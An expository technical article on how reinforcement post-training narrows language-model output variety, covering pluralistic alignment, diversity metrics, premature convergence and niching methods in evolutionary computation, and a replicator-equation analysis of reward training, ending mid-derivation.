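# Diversity loss in reinforcement post-training and what it means for pluralistic alignment

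## What pluralistic alignment asks of a model, and how output variety is measured

A large language model generates one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can lead to many different responses. Developers first train the model to predict text and then train it further to follow instructions and get answers right. This further training tends to make the model's responses to any one prompt more alike, and a large fall in variety is called diversity collapse. Researchers in evolutionary computation, the branch of computer science that solves problems by breeding and selecting candidate solutions, had earlier used the term premature convergence for a similar failure, in which the search settles on similar candidates before finding better ones.

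Some of the variety lost in reward training was worthless, such as the variety among wrong answers to an arithmetic problem. But people who use the same model disagree about religion, public spending and how to bring up children, and a model that can offer only one outlook serves some of them badly. Pluralistic alignment is the effort to build AI systems that work for people with different values. Whether reward training hinders this effort depends on what such a system must be able to do and which kind of variety researchers measure.

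### From base model to assistant

Training on text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. The methods used to train it further are called post-training. Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* how these methods developed around learning from human preferences.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses by raising the probability it gives to each one. If each prompt has only one example, the model optimizes the objective by giving that example a probability of one, so SFT can narrow the range of a model's outputs before any reward is used.

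Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from people's choices between responses. Developers fit a reward model to those choices, a second network that gives any response a score, and then adjust the language model to earn high scores. They usually add a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from a reference model, which is often the model as it stood before this stage. Call the language model a policy π, meaning a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x. RLHF then maximizes

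E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r is the reward and a larger β holds the policy closer to the reference model π_ref. (Notation varies: Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, use β for the inverse of this quantity.) Direct preference optimization (DPO) targets the same objective but fits the policy straight to pairs of preferred and rejected responses, with no separate reward model.

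Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that scores answers, for example by running code against tests or comparing a final number with the known answer. Training maximizes the expected score. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for RLVR, samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

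Few models go through all of these steps. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, notes that developers of reasoning models and agents often skip preference tuning. *Olmo 3* (2025) openly releases some models trained with SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning in turn, and others trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, so researchers can measure variety after each step.

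### Three forms of pluralism

A reward model gives each response one number. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object that this kind of preference training assumes a model should fit the "average" human preference, and so treats disagreement between people as noise. They define three ways a model might be pluralistic.

An Overton-pluralistic model covers all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, political science's term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. The model can cover all of these answers in one long response.

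A steerably pluralistic model answers questions in a way that faithfully reflects a requested attribute, such as a culture, a school of philosophy or a particular value.

A model is distributionally pluralistic, relative to some population, if it is as likely to give each answer as the members of that population are.

These differ on almost any contested question. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) reprints a Pew Research Center survey question on what priority the US federal government should give to increasing spending on education. Of the respondents, 53.8% called it a top priority, 34.0% important but not a top priority, and 8.2% a lower priority, while 3.9% said the government should not do it.

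A model that always responds with the same essay, setting out all four positions and the reasons for each, has Overton pluralism. But when it has to choose one option, it may choose "a top priority" every time. If it does, the gap between the model and the public can be measured by total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, which is also the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. Here the distance is 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1.

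A model that picks options in exactly the survey's proportions has perfect distributional pluralism, but a user who asks once gets only one view. If the model keeps drawing from the same proportions after a user asks for the case against more spending, it also lacks steerable pluralism. A model that calls education a top priority by default, but argues faithfully for whichever position the user names, has only steerable pluralism.

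Even a good score on the right form can hide a failure. Suppose a model matches the public on the two popular options, but moves all the remaining respondents into "a lower priority" and never answers that the government should not do it. The total variation distance is only about 0.04, even though a minority position has vanished. For this reason, Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, recommend a separate check for missing answers. They also construct a case with two equally large groups, in which 80% of one group and 20% of the other favour an option. A model that swaps the two groups' answers matches the whole population perfectly but is off by 0.6 on each group. For Overton pluralism, they pair coverage, the share of human-supported views that the model includes, with validity, the share of the model's views that people support, because a model could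 otherwise score well by inventing opinions.

Each form also has problems that measurement can't fix. Sorensen and colleagues warn that Overton pluralism can lead to false balance, that steering by broad attributes can produce stereotypes, and that a distributionally pluralistic model repeats harmful opinions as often as the population holds them. They also ask whose distribution a general assistant should match, and I doubt that question has a good answer.

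For an assistant that talks with one person at a time, coverage and steering seem to matter more than matching proportions, which is mainly what a simulated survey needs.

The difference affects how to interpret evidence of diversity collapse. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports the argument that Overton pluralism is compatible with current alignment practice, because longer conversational answers typically include a few perspectives already. If a model produces the same balanced essay ten times, there is no variety across samples, but each reader still sees all the views in the essay.

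### Default behaviour and what a model can still do

Most tests of variety give a model the same prompt many times, without specifying a viewpoint, and compare the responses. These tests measure the model's default behaviour. Dierking and colleagues distinguish this from steerability, the model's ability to adopt a viewpoint faithfully when told to. In their example, an assistant suggests a recipe with animal products by default, but should change it on learning that the user is vegan.

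Default collapse occurs when a model's ordinary responses concentrate on one perspective, and steerability loss occurs when instructions to take another perspective work less well, need stronger or less natural wording, or stop working. Both come in degrees, and neither implies the other. A narrow default with full steerability is a fairly mild problem, since users can get another perspective with a one-sentence request, though only if they know to ask. Losing the ability to argue the other side is worse. If a model's repertoire means the distinct acceptable responses it can produce by default or on request, even a large fall in default variety does not by itself show that the repertoire has shrunk.

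### Viewpoints, creative range and alternative solutions

What a user could lose when outputs become less varied also depends on the request. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, sort requests into eight categories according to which differences would matter to the user. Users don't want varied answers to "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" When they ask for advice or an opinion, the differences that matter are between views. For a story or a riddle, they are in creative elements such as plot, genre and setting. For a mathematics problem, they are in the method, since the final answer should stay the same.

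Reward training could therefore do three kinds of damage. It could remove minority viewpoints, shrink creative range so that everyone who asks for a story gets a variation on one plot, or stop the model from exploring alternative solutions, which hurts most when the usual method fails on a hard problem. A finding about one of these does not necessarily apply to the others. For example, a model that has lost its second-best way of solving an equation may still explain both sides of an argument about taxes.

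The categories sometimes overlap. In *EliteReplay*, Moussa, Lee and Kumar (2026) study models that translate questions into database queries. They point out that "employees of a department" could mean the current staff or everyone who ever worked there. Two correct queries can therefore reflect different readings of what the user wanted.

### Measuring variety: a worked example

One problem on Jain and colleagues' list is to find how many divisors 196 has. The answer is nine. Suppose two models each answer ten times and are right eight times. Model A gets all eight correct answers by factorizing 196 into 2² × 7², adding one to each exponent, and multiplying the results. Model B uses that method for four of its correct answers, pairs the divisors below the square root with those above it for two, and tests every number from 1 to 196 for the other two.

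| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1: chance that one answer is correct | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Pass@2: chance that at least one of two is correct | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Average distance between correct answers | 0 | 0.71 |
| Vendi score: effective number of different correct answers | 1 | 2.83 |
| Contradiction score of the correct final answers | 0 | 0 |
| Distinct correct strategies expected in two draws | 0.98 | 1.42 |
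| Distinct correct strategies in all ten | 1 | 3 |

The distances and Vendi scores here assume that two answers are identical if they use the same method and completely different otherwise. Real measures only approximate this ideal.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The usual estimator, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where n is the number of answers sampled, c is the number that are correct, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With ten answers, eight correct and k = 2, that is 1 − 1/45. The formula doesn't account for the methods used, so two models with the same n and c tie at every k, even if one uses more methods. Researchers still often use pass@k as a proxy for diversity, reasoning that a model with more approaches has more chances to find one that works. Moussa and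 colleagues found that this proxy fails for two trained models, which scored 74.8% and 73.7% with 128 samples per question even though one produced 9.1 distinct correct strategies per question and the other 6.2.

Token entropy takes the least computation of any measure, because it uses probabilities the model already produces. At each step it equals −Σ p log p over the possible next tokens, which is zero when one token is certain and rises as the probability spreads out. It can be badly misleading about variety in meaning. Suppose Model B's first token determines which of three methods it uses, with probabilities of a half, a quarter and a quarter. Its entropy at that step is 1.04 (using natural logarithms). If Model A opens with "First", "To" or "We" equally often and then always factorizes, its entropy at that step is 1.10, higher than Model B's, although it uses only one method.

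Embedding distance tracks differences in content better than word-based measures do. An embedding model turns each response into a list of numbers, placing texts with similar meanings near one another, and researchers average the distance over all pairs of responses. In *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*, Stasaski and Hearst (2022) compared measures on sets of replies that crowdworkers had written to be either similar or different in content, always with varied wording. Correlation with the intended diversity was 0.34 for a count of distinct word sequences, 0.59 for sentence embeddings and 0.63 for human judges. Jain and colleagues had people label 105 pairs of responses as the same or meaningfully different, and embeddings correlated with the majority label at 0.78, against 0.63 for vocabulary. On questions with one right answer, the correlation for embeddings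 fell to 0.43. The study left out mathematics problems because the annotators lacked the training to judge them, so it doesn't show whether embeddings can distinguish solution strategies.

Average distance also levels off as the number of different kinds of response grows. For a large sample split evenly between completely different kinds, it is 0.5 with two kinds, 0.75 with four and 0.875 with eight, so each doubling adds half as much as the one before. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 embedding measures on three components of diversity: how many categories there are, how evenly the items fill them, and how far apart the categories are. Several alternatives beat average pairwise distance, the most popular measure, on all three. The tests used collections of 10,000 items, so the ranking may not hold for the ten or twenty responses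 compared in a typical study of diversity collapse.

The Vendi score, adapted from ecology by Friedman and Dieng in *The Vendi Score* (2022), avoids the flattening. It equals exp(−Σ λ log λ), where the λ are the eigenvalues of the n × n matrix of similarities between responses, divided by n. This is the effective number of distinct responses. When any two responses are either identical or completely different, the nonzero eigenvalues are the shares of each kind. A sample that is 90% one kind and 10% another scores 1.38 rather than 2, because the rare kind adds little. Model B's shares of a half, a quarter and a quarter give 2.83.

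The Vendi score doesn't account for correctness, so a model that writes varied nonsense scores high, and Friedman and Dieng advise using a quality measure alongside it. The score also depends on the choice of similarity function. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) track the Olmo 3 models stage by stage. They compute both the Vendi score and the average distance from the same embeddings, and they caution that agreement between the two is therefore not independent confirmation.

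Contradiction scoring tries to distinguish a disagreement from a change of subject, which neither embedding measure does. For each ordered pair of responses, a classifier decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Stasaski and Hearst add up −1 for each entailment, +1 for each contradiction and 0 for each neutral pair. For example, three responses to the education question might say that spending should be a top priority, that it should come before nearly everything else, and that the government should not raise it at all. If the classifier treats the two favourable responses as entailing each other and the unfavourable one as contradicting both, in either order, the six comparisons add up to +2. Karouzos and colleagues rescale the score so that 0 means the responses all entail one another, 1 means they are neutral, and anything above 1 means contradictions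 outweigh entailments. On that scale, the three responses score 1.33.

The measure is useless for the divisors problem because every correct answer ends in nine, whatever the method. A high score on an opinion question is also hard to interpret because, as Karouzos and colleagues concede, it could come from a model that voices several positions or from one that is merely incoherent.

Where strategies can be counted, counting them is the most direct way to measure variety. Moussa and colleagues parse each database query into a tree of its operations and treat correct queries with different structures as different strategies. Their measure U@k is the expected number of distinct correct strategies among k samples. It applies the pass@k formula to each strategy and adds the results. For Model B and k = 2, this gives 0.67 + 0.38 + 0.38, or 1.42 when the terms are summed before rounding. Two other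 measures supplement this count. Effective diversity is the average difference between two samples over all pairs, scoring a pair as zero unless both are correct. Strategy retention is the share of the base model's correct strategies that the trained model still produces. It is needed because the number of strategies can stay the same even if training replaces old ones with new ones.

These measures all need a checker for correctness and a rule for when two solutions differ, and the counts depend on that rule. A program can parse queries because they have a formal structure, but opinions have none, so researchers have to rely on people or another language model to count viewpoints. Language models are not yet reliable at this. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) tested them on paragraphs that mixed a known number of opinions, and the models tended to overcount them. Automated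 counts could therefore make a narrow set of responses look broader than it is.

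## What evolutionary computation found about premature convergence

The best-known tool of evolutionary computation is the genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate solutions and changes it over many generations.

*Investigating the effects Diversity Mechanisms have on Evolutionary Algorithms in Dynamic Environments* (Hughes, 2016) describes how an evolutionary algorithm usually works. The program generates candidates at random, often as strings of bits, and scores each one with a fitness function. It then picks parents, giving fitter candidates a better chance. Crossover joins part of one parent's string to part of another's, and mutation changes a few bits at random. The new candidates compete with the old ones for places in the next generation, and the cycle repeats until some candidate is good enough or the computing budget runs out. An engineer designing an antenna, for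 example, could encode its shape in the bits and use a simulator to score each design.

When a genetic algorithm converges prematurely, its population collapses into copies of one string or into very similar strings. *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Sudholt, 2018), a survey of mathematical results, explains that crossing two nearly identical parents produces a child much like both, which mutation alone could have produced. In the worst case, a population of a thousand candidates searches no better than a single candidate would, and maintaining the other 999 takes extra computation.

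In a 1975 dissertation, Kenneth De Jong counted a gene (one position in the string) as converged when 95% of the population had the same value there. The criterion allows for mutation, which keeps producing a few exceptions. But it can't show whether the convergence is premature, because a population that has found the best possible solution also converges. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher would have to know whether the search had missed a better solution.

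### Selection pressure and drift

One of the two reasons variety disappears is selection pressure, meaning how strongly the search favours its best candidates over average ones. In tournament selection, a common method, the program draws s candidates at random and makes the fittest a parent. Larger values of s increase the pressure, and Miller and Goldberg's *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise* gives a model that predicts by how much.

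Takeover time puts this on a scale of generations. As Rudolph defines it, the population starts with a single copy of the best candidate, selection acts alone, and the takeover time is how long the copies take to fill the population. Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, estimate it with a short calculation. Let Q be the share of the population that is not a copy of the best candidate. A tournament misses the best candidate only if all s draws miss it, so Q becomes Q^s after one generation and Q^(s^t) after t generations. In a population of n, Q starts at 1 − 1/n. Takeover is practically complete when Q has fallen to 1/n, which happens when s^t is about n ln n. The takeover time is therefore about

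(ln n + ln ln n) / ln s.

For n = 1,000, the numerator is 8.84. The takeover time is about 13 generations with tournaments of two and about 4 with tournaments of eight. The formula doesn't depend on how much better the best candidate is, because a tournament compares ranks. A slightly better candidate takes over as fast as one that is twice as good.

The size of the gap does matter in fitness-proportionate selection, where a candidate's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score. Every generation, selection multiplies each group's share of the population by its score, then rescales the shares so that they add up to one. Theorists use the same equation when they describe reward training as natural selection. Suppose half the population scores 1.0 and half scores 0.8. The ratio between the groups grows 1.25 times per generation, and after 21 generations the better group holds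 99% of the population. If the weaker group scores 0.99 instead, the better group still reaches 99%, but it takes about 460 generations.

These equations leave out mutation and crossover, and they assume that selection always produces its average result. Variety also disappears by chance. When the program draws parents at random from equally fit candidates, some are copied several times and others not at all, and a variant that isn't copied is lost. Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025) study this drift, which is faster in small populations, in *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*.

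Small populations lose diversity faster, even when all the parents are equally good. Suppose each of n children copies a parent drawn at random. Two children have the same parent with probability 1/n, so the chance that two members of the population differ is multiplied by 1 − 1/n each generation. That chance halves in about 690 generations in a population of 1,000, but in about seven in a population of ten.

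Weakening selection does not always prevent premature convergence. Gulayeva and colleagues note that when selection pressure is low, the search becomes almost independent of fitness, and drift can itself cause premature convergence. The method of drawing parents also affects drift. If the program spins a roulette wheel separately for each parent, one candidate can in principle be chosen every time. If it spins once and reads off evenly spaced pointers, one for each parent, equally fit candidates get exactly one copy each, and drift stops. Some randomness can help a search, so Gulayeva and colleagues aim to control drift rather than eliminate it.

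### Crowding, fitness sharing and islands

Niching methods change which candidates compete with each other, so that different groups can survive together. In De Jong's original crowding method, each child replaces the most similar member of a small random sample from the population. A later version, deterministic crowding, takes two parents, produces two children by crossover and mutation, and matches each child with the parent it resembles more. The child replaces that parent only if it is fitter. A good candidate in one part of the search space therefore can't push out a weaker one in another.

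Fitness sharing makes similar candidates divide their fitness. The program replaces the fitness f(i) of candidate i with

f(i) / Σ sh(d(i, j)),

where the sum runs over every candidate j in the population, including i itself. The sharing function sh is 1 when the distance d is zero, falls to 0 at a chosen sharing radius, and stays at 0 beyond it.

With 100 candidates on two peaks, one of height 1.0 and one of height 0.8, fitness sharing divides each candidate's fitness by the number on its peak, assuming that the peaks are further apart than the sharing radius and that all candidates on a peak are identical. If 90 are on the higher peak, each has a shared fitness of 1.0/90, or 0.011. The ten on the lower peak each have 0.8/10, or 0.080, so selection favours them about seven to one. This advantage disappears when shared fitness is equal on both peaks. The population therefore settles near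 56 on the higher peak and 44 on the lower, in proportion to the heights, whereas without sharing the lower peak would have emptied.

A related method, clearing, lets only the best few candidates within a radius keep their fitness and sets the rest to zero. Hughes points out that it divides the population evenly between the peaks, whatever their heights. Choosing between the two methods means deciding whether a less successful alternative should get a smaller share of the population or an equal one.

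Island models divide the population into subpopulations that evolve separately and occasionally exchange copies of good candidates. They don't need a measure of similarity. Separation slows the spread of any one candidate, and migration can bring a better solution to an island that is stuck.

### What the theorems establish

Mathematicians have proved how long simple versions of these algorithms take. The clearest comparison in Sudholt's survey uses a test problem called TwoMax, in which the fitness of a string of n bits is the number of ones or zeros, whichever is larger. The two equally high peaks are all ones and all zeros, and the task is to find both.

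The basic algorithm keeps μ strings. At each step it copies a random one, flips each bit with probability 1/n, and replaces the worst string if the new one is at least as good. Selection pressure is quite low because fitness doesn't affect which string is copied, but the population still usually ends up on one hill. When a string reaches the top of one hill, the algorithm easily makes more copies of it, and these displace the strings still climbing the other hill.

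| Change to the basic algorithm | Population size μ | Expected steps to find both peaks |
|---|---|---|
| None | Well below n/log n | At least of order n^n |
| No two identical strings | Well below √n | At least of order n^(n−1) |
| No two strings with equal fitness | Any size polynomial in n | At least exponential in n |
| Deterministic crowding | Any size polynomial in n | Of order μn log n, if it finds both |
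| Fitness sharing | 3 or more | Of order μn log n |
| Clearing, one winner per niche, radius n/2 | At least n²/4, polynomial in n | Of order μn log n |

Banning identical strings fails because the population fills up with near-copies of the first peak, such as strings with a single one when the peak is the all-zeros string. Banning strings of equal fitness fails because two equally fit strings on opposite hills count as duplicates, so a new string on one hill can replace the alternative the search needs on the other.

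Crowding works here because each string competes only with its own descendant, so the population behaves like μ separate hill climbers, each equally likely to reach either peak. The probability that the final population includes both peaks is at least 1 − 2^(1−μ), which is 99.8% for ten strings but only 50% for two.

Fitness sharing pulls the population apart, but it can backfire. With only two strings, both end up on the same peak more than half the time. If the algorithm also produces two children at a time, it almost certainly gets stuck this way when n is large. A successful group with many children has to split its fitness among so many members that the whole group can die out, and Sudholt describes a case in which the population loses every copy of the best solution.

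In island models, the outcome depends on how often solutions migrate between islands. One proof concerns the search for an Eulerian cycle, a route that uses every edge exactly once, in a network of m edges that form two loops meeting at a point. A search that reaches the meeting point makes a bad choice with probability 1/3, and then needs time of order m⁴ instead of m³. If λ islands choose independently, the chance that all choose badly is 3^(−λ). For 1,000 edges, seven islands reduce that chance to about 1 in 2,200, enough to offset the thousandfold slowdown. But if the islands exchange solutions too often, the first to reach the meeting point spreads its choice to the others before they make their own, and the expected time returns to almost m⁴.

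Complete isolation can also fail. Lässig and Sudholt built a problem with a long series of decisions, where a wrong choice leads to a dead end. A single population takes the right path about half the time at each decision, so it gets through ten stages about once in a thousand runs, and running several populations separately barely helps. Islands that exchange solutions at well-chosen intervals succeed, because solutions from islands on the right path replace those on islands that are stuck. Random mutation then makes the islands diverge again before the next decision.

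Researchers designed these artificial problems to be easy to analyse. The theorems show how each mechanism can succeed or fail, but not how often practical problems have the same structure.

### Lexicase selection

Many problems consist of separate tests. For example, an evolved program may have to turn each of 200 inputs into the right output. A tournament adds up each program's errors over all the tests, which hides how the programs differ. Lexicase selection, which Lee Spector proposed in 2012, considers the tests one at a time. To choose each parent, it shuffles the tests, keeps only the programs that did best on the first test, then keeps the best of those on the second, and continues until one program remains. If several programs remain after the last test, it picks one at random.

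Suppose program P passes tests 1, 2 and 3, program Q passes tests 1 and 2, and program R passes only test 4. R has the lowest total, so it wins a tournament only if every program drawn is R. Under lexicase selection, R becomes the parent whenever test 4 comes first, which happens a quarter of the time. P wins the rest of the time. Q never wins, because P passes every test Q passes, plus test 3. Lexicase selection protects R because R passes a test the others fail, but it doesn't protect a program just for being different.

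*Lexicase selection for program synthesis* (Helmuth, McPhee and Spector, 2015) compared three selection methods on eight introductory programming problems. Each method had 100 runs per problem, with 1,000 programs evolving for up to 300 generations. Lexicase selection solved the problem in 237 of 800 runs and tournament selection in 47. Implicit fitness sharing, which gives more reward for tests that fewer programs pass, succeeded in 40.

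*Effects of Lexicase and Tournament Selection on Diversity Recovery and Maintenance* (2016), by the same authors, studied whether a population can regain variety after losing it. They saved 12 populations partway through evolution on two of the programming problems. Four were highly diverse, four had little diversity, and four had just had a sudden drop in diversity. They restarted each population 100 times with lexicase selection and 100 times with tournaments of seven, and followed each run for 20 generations. They measured error diversity, the share of programs with a distinct pattern of errors across the tests.

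In the diverse populations, this share began above 90%, and lexicase selection kept it high. Tournament selection reduced it to around 50% within five to ten generations on one of the two problems. The low-diversity populations began at 15% or less. On that problem, their median under lexicase selection passed 50% by generation 8 for one population and generation 4 for the other, while tournament selection produced almost no recovery. Recovery was slower after a sudden loss of diversity. Over the 20 generations, two of the four populations regained about 20 and 15 percentage points under lexicase selection, while three of the four lost more diversity under tournament selection.

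Every run started from the same saved population, which makes this a fair test of the selection method. But some populations kept collapsing even under lexicase selection. Helmuth and colleagues think that in these cases one unusually good program sometimes became the parent of most of the next generation.

It is harder to show that the extra variety is the reason more problems get solved. Helmuth, Pantridge and Spector (2020) stopped lexicase selection from choosing specialists such as R, and both performance and diversity fell. This links both to the selection of specialists but doesn't show that one causes the other. Their earlier comparison of eight problems also counted clusters of programs that did well on different tests. On two problems that lexicase selection solved more than 70 times out of 100, it had about as few clusters as tournaments did. They took this as evidence against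 their own idea that lexicase selection works by maintaining groups of programs with different abilities that crossover can combine. *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?* (2025), a critical reflection on lexicase selection, reopens the comparison with tournaments.

### Novelty search and MAP-Elites

On a deceptive problem, the route to the best solution passes through worse ones. Novelty search handles this by ignoring the objective during selection. The user defines a distance between behaviours, and the algorithm selects candidates that are far from their nearest neighbours in the current population and in an archive of earlier candidates. The search stops when a candidate happens to solve the problem.

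In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley used simulated robots in mazes to show that rewarding progress toward a goal can keep a search from reaching it. In the harder maze, walls blocked the direct way to the goal, so robots that tried to get closer ended up in dead ends. One version of the algorithm rewarded robots for finishing near the goal, and the other for finishing somewhere new. Rewarding novelty solved the maze in 39 of 40 runs. Rewarding closeness solved it in 3, no better than selecting parents at random, which solved it in 4. The measure of novelty suited the task, because a search that keeps reaching new places in a closed maze must eventually reach the goal. Mouret and Clune note in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) that novelty search works less well when the space of possible behaviours is very large.

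Mouret and Clune's algorithm, MAP-Elites, reintroduces selection for performance. It is a form of quality-diversity search, which keeps the best candidate found for each distinct kind of behaviour. The user chooses a few features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides each into ranges to make a grid. The algorithm places some random candidates in the grid, then repeatedly picks a filled cell at random, makes a mutated copy of the candidate there, and measures the copy's features and performance. The copy goes into the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or holds a worse candidate, so a robot competes only with others of similar height and weight.

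In one experiment, Mouret and Clune evolved small neural networks to detect patterns in an eight-pixel image. The grid sorted networks by how modular they were and how much wiring they used. Over 20 runs per method, MAP-Elites beat a standard evolutionary algorithm, a form of novelty search with local competition, and random sampling. It filled more cells and filled them with better networks. It also found the best single network, even though only the standard algorithm optimized for performance alone. When Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of four of the resulting networks, they found that the lineages crossed distant parts of the grid, so networks kept in one region had led to good networks in another.

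Another experiment evolved soft robots made of up to 1,000 small blocks and scored them on speed. MAP-Elites again filled far more of the grid, but its fastest robot was not significantly faster than those from the two competing methods. In the cells each method filled, MAP-Elites' robots fell significantly further short of the best known robot for the cell than the other methods' robots did. MAP-Elites had spread the same number of trials over many more kinds of robot. This comparison used only the five to eight runs per method that had finished in time, and Mouret and Clune called all their data preliminary. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (Vassiliades and Mouret, 2018) also lists the large number of trials as a drawback of the method.

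### Deciding what counts as different

Preserving variety may not be worthwhile when the user needs only one good answer. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (Wang, Hu and Bing, 2025) used a genetic algorithm to improve prompts for language models by deleting tokens. The populations of prompts converged prematurely, so the paper tested several remedies on a task in which the small model GPT-2 classified reviews. Fitness sharing made slow progress. A much simpler rule did better by letting only new prompts compete for places in the next generation, so a successful old prompt couldn't stay indefinitely. Of the other remedies, restarting from randomly mutated prompts whenever progress stopped worked best.

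Wang and colleagues suspect that fitness sharing was too sensitive to the scale of their scores. Their definition of similarity may have contributed, since they set the sharing radius at two tokens, and prompts that differ by two tokens can be practically the same. The result is an average over three starting prompts on one task, so it is weak evidence against fitness sharing in general.

A method that works with one definition of difference can fail with another, as clearing does on TwoMax. If the distance between two strings is the difference in their number of ones, then with a radius of one and a large enough population, clearing keeps a string for every possible number of ones and so finds both peaks. If the distance is the number of positions at which the strings differ, the same radius removes only exact duplicates, so clearing fails in the same way as a ban on identical strings.

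MAP-Elites preserves variety only in the features its user picked, and it can't add new ones during the search. Lexicase selection can protect an ability only if some test measures it. Island models and the simplest form of crowding don't need a definition of difference, but they can't guarantee that the groups they keep apart will become different.

Different measures of diversity can also give conflicting results. *Characterizing the Effects of Random Subsampling on Lexicase Selection* (Ferguson et al., 2020) tested versions of lexicase selection that use only some of the tests at a time. These versions were worse at preserving specialists but seemed to do better on behavioural diversity.

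Programs can vary widely on a chosen measure even when none of them solves the problem. One of the eight programming problems in the 2015 comparison required programs to compute a checksum, a single character derived from the whole input, and print it after a fixed phrase. Under lexicase selection, more than three quarters of the programs had distinct patterns of errors, but none of the 100 runs solved the problem. The programs had learned to print the phrase but guessed different characters to follow it.

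Mutation easily produces random variety, but a useful alternative is much harder to replace once it has gone. On TwoMax with 100 bits, a population that has collapsed onto all zeros still produces new strings at every step, but the chance that a mutation turns all zeros into all ones, the other peak, is 1 in 10^200. More random variation would not recover that peak in any practical amount of time, whereas keeping a few strings on its slope would have been enough. A language model's answers can likewise keep varying in their wording, or in their mistakes, after a second method or a minority view has disappeared.

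## Reward training treated mathematically as natural selection

The arithmetic of fitness-proportionate selection can also describe the reward training of a language model. Each possible response to a prompt is like a type in a population, with its probability as its population share and its reward as its fitness. Training makes some responses more probable at the expense of others, which takes the place of reproduction. Theorists can use this comparison to ask whether reward training removes only bad answers or some good ones too.

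### The replicator equation

Let p_i be the probability of response i, r_i its reward, and r̄ = Σ p_j r_j the average reward. In a short time dt, selection multiplies p_i by 1 + r_i dt. The new values add up to 1 + r̄ dt, and dividing by this total gives

p_i (1 + r_i dt) / (1 + r̄ dt) ≈ p_i + p_i (r_i − r̄) dt.

As dt shrinks, this becomes the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory:

dp_i/dt = p_i (r_i − r̄).

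A response's probability therefore grows in proportion to its reward advantage over the average. Dividing by p_i gives the growth rate of log p_i, and subtracting one response's rate from another's gives

d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = r_i − r_j.

If two rewards differ, the ratio between the probabilities grows exponentially. If they are equal, it never changes.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer A with probability 0.5, another correct answer B with probability 0.3, and a wrong answer C with probability 0.2. Correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, so the average reward is 0.8. At first, A's probability grows at a rate of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, B's grows at 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, and C's shrinks at 0.16. A and B keep their 5:3 ratio throughout and end up at 0.625 and 0.375. The model's entropy falls from 1.03 to 0.66 even though both correct answers survive, so a fall in entropy can't by itself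 show that a model has lost anything useful.

### Ordinary gradient ascent favours common answers

Training adjusts a network's parameters, and the probabilities change as a result. In the simplest case, a softmax policy has one adjustable number z_i, called a logit, for each response, and p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ e^(z_j). The gradient of the average reward is then

∂r̄/∂z_i = p_i (r_i − r̄).

The right-hand side is the same as in the replicator equation, but here it is the rate at which ordinary gradient ascent changes the logit. Since log(p_i/p_j) = z_i − z_j, the ratio between two responses follows

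d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i (r_i − r̄) − p_j (r_j − r̄).

Each advantage is now multiplied by the response's probability, so a common response gains more than a rare one with the same reward.

Natural gradient ascent removes this factor. It measures step size by how much the output distribution changes, which means multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, F = diag(p) − pp^T. The ordinary gradient is F times the reward vector, so the matrices cancel and each logit rises at the rate r_i. (F has no inverse in the direction that raises all logits equally, but that direction doesn't affect the probabilities.) The log-ratio then changes at the rate r_i − r_j, which is the replicator equation. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck et al., 2026) gives this derivation alongside an analysis of the ordinary gradient.

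In the example, ordinary gradient ascent increases the log-ratio of A to B at the rate (p_A − p_B)(1 − r̄), which starts at 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. A lemma in the same paper gives a way to check this rate. If v_i = e^(−z_i) and Z = Σ e^(z_j), ordinary gradient ascent changes v_i at the rate −(r_i − r̄)/Z, so the difference between the v values of two equally rewarded answers stays constant. If the logits start at the logarithms of the probabilities, v_A starts at 2 and v_B at 3.33, a difference of 1.33. The ratio p_A/p_B equals v_B/v_A, or 1 + 1.33/v_A, so it starts at 1.67 and rises as v_A falls. Differentiating its logarithm gives the same rate, (p_A − p_B)(1 − r̄).

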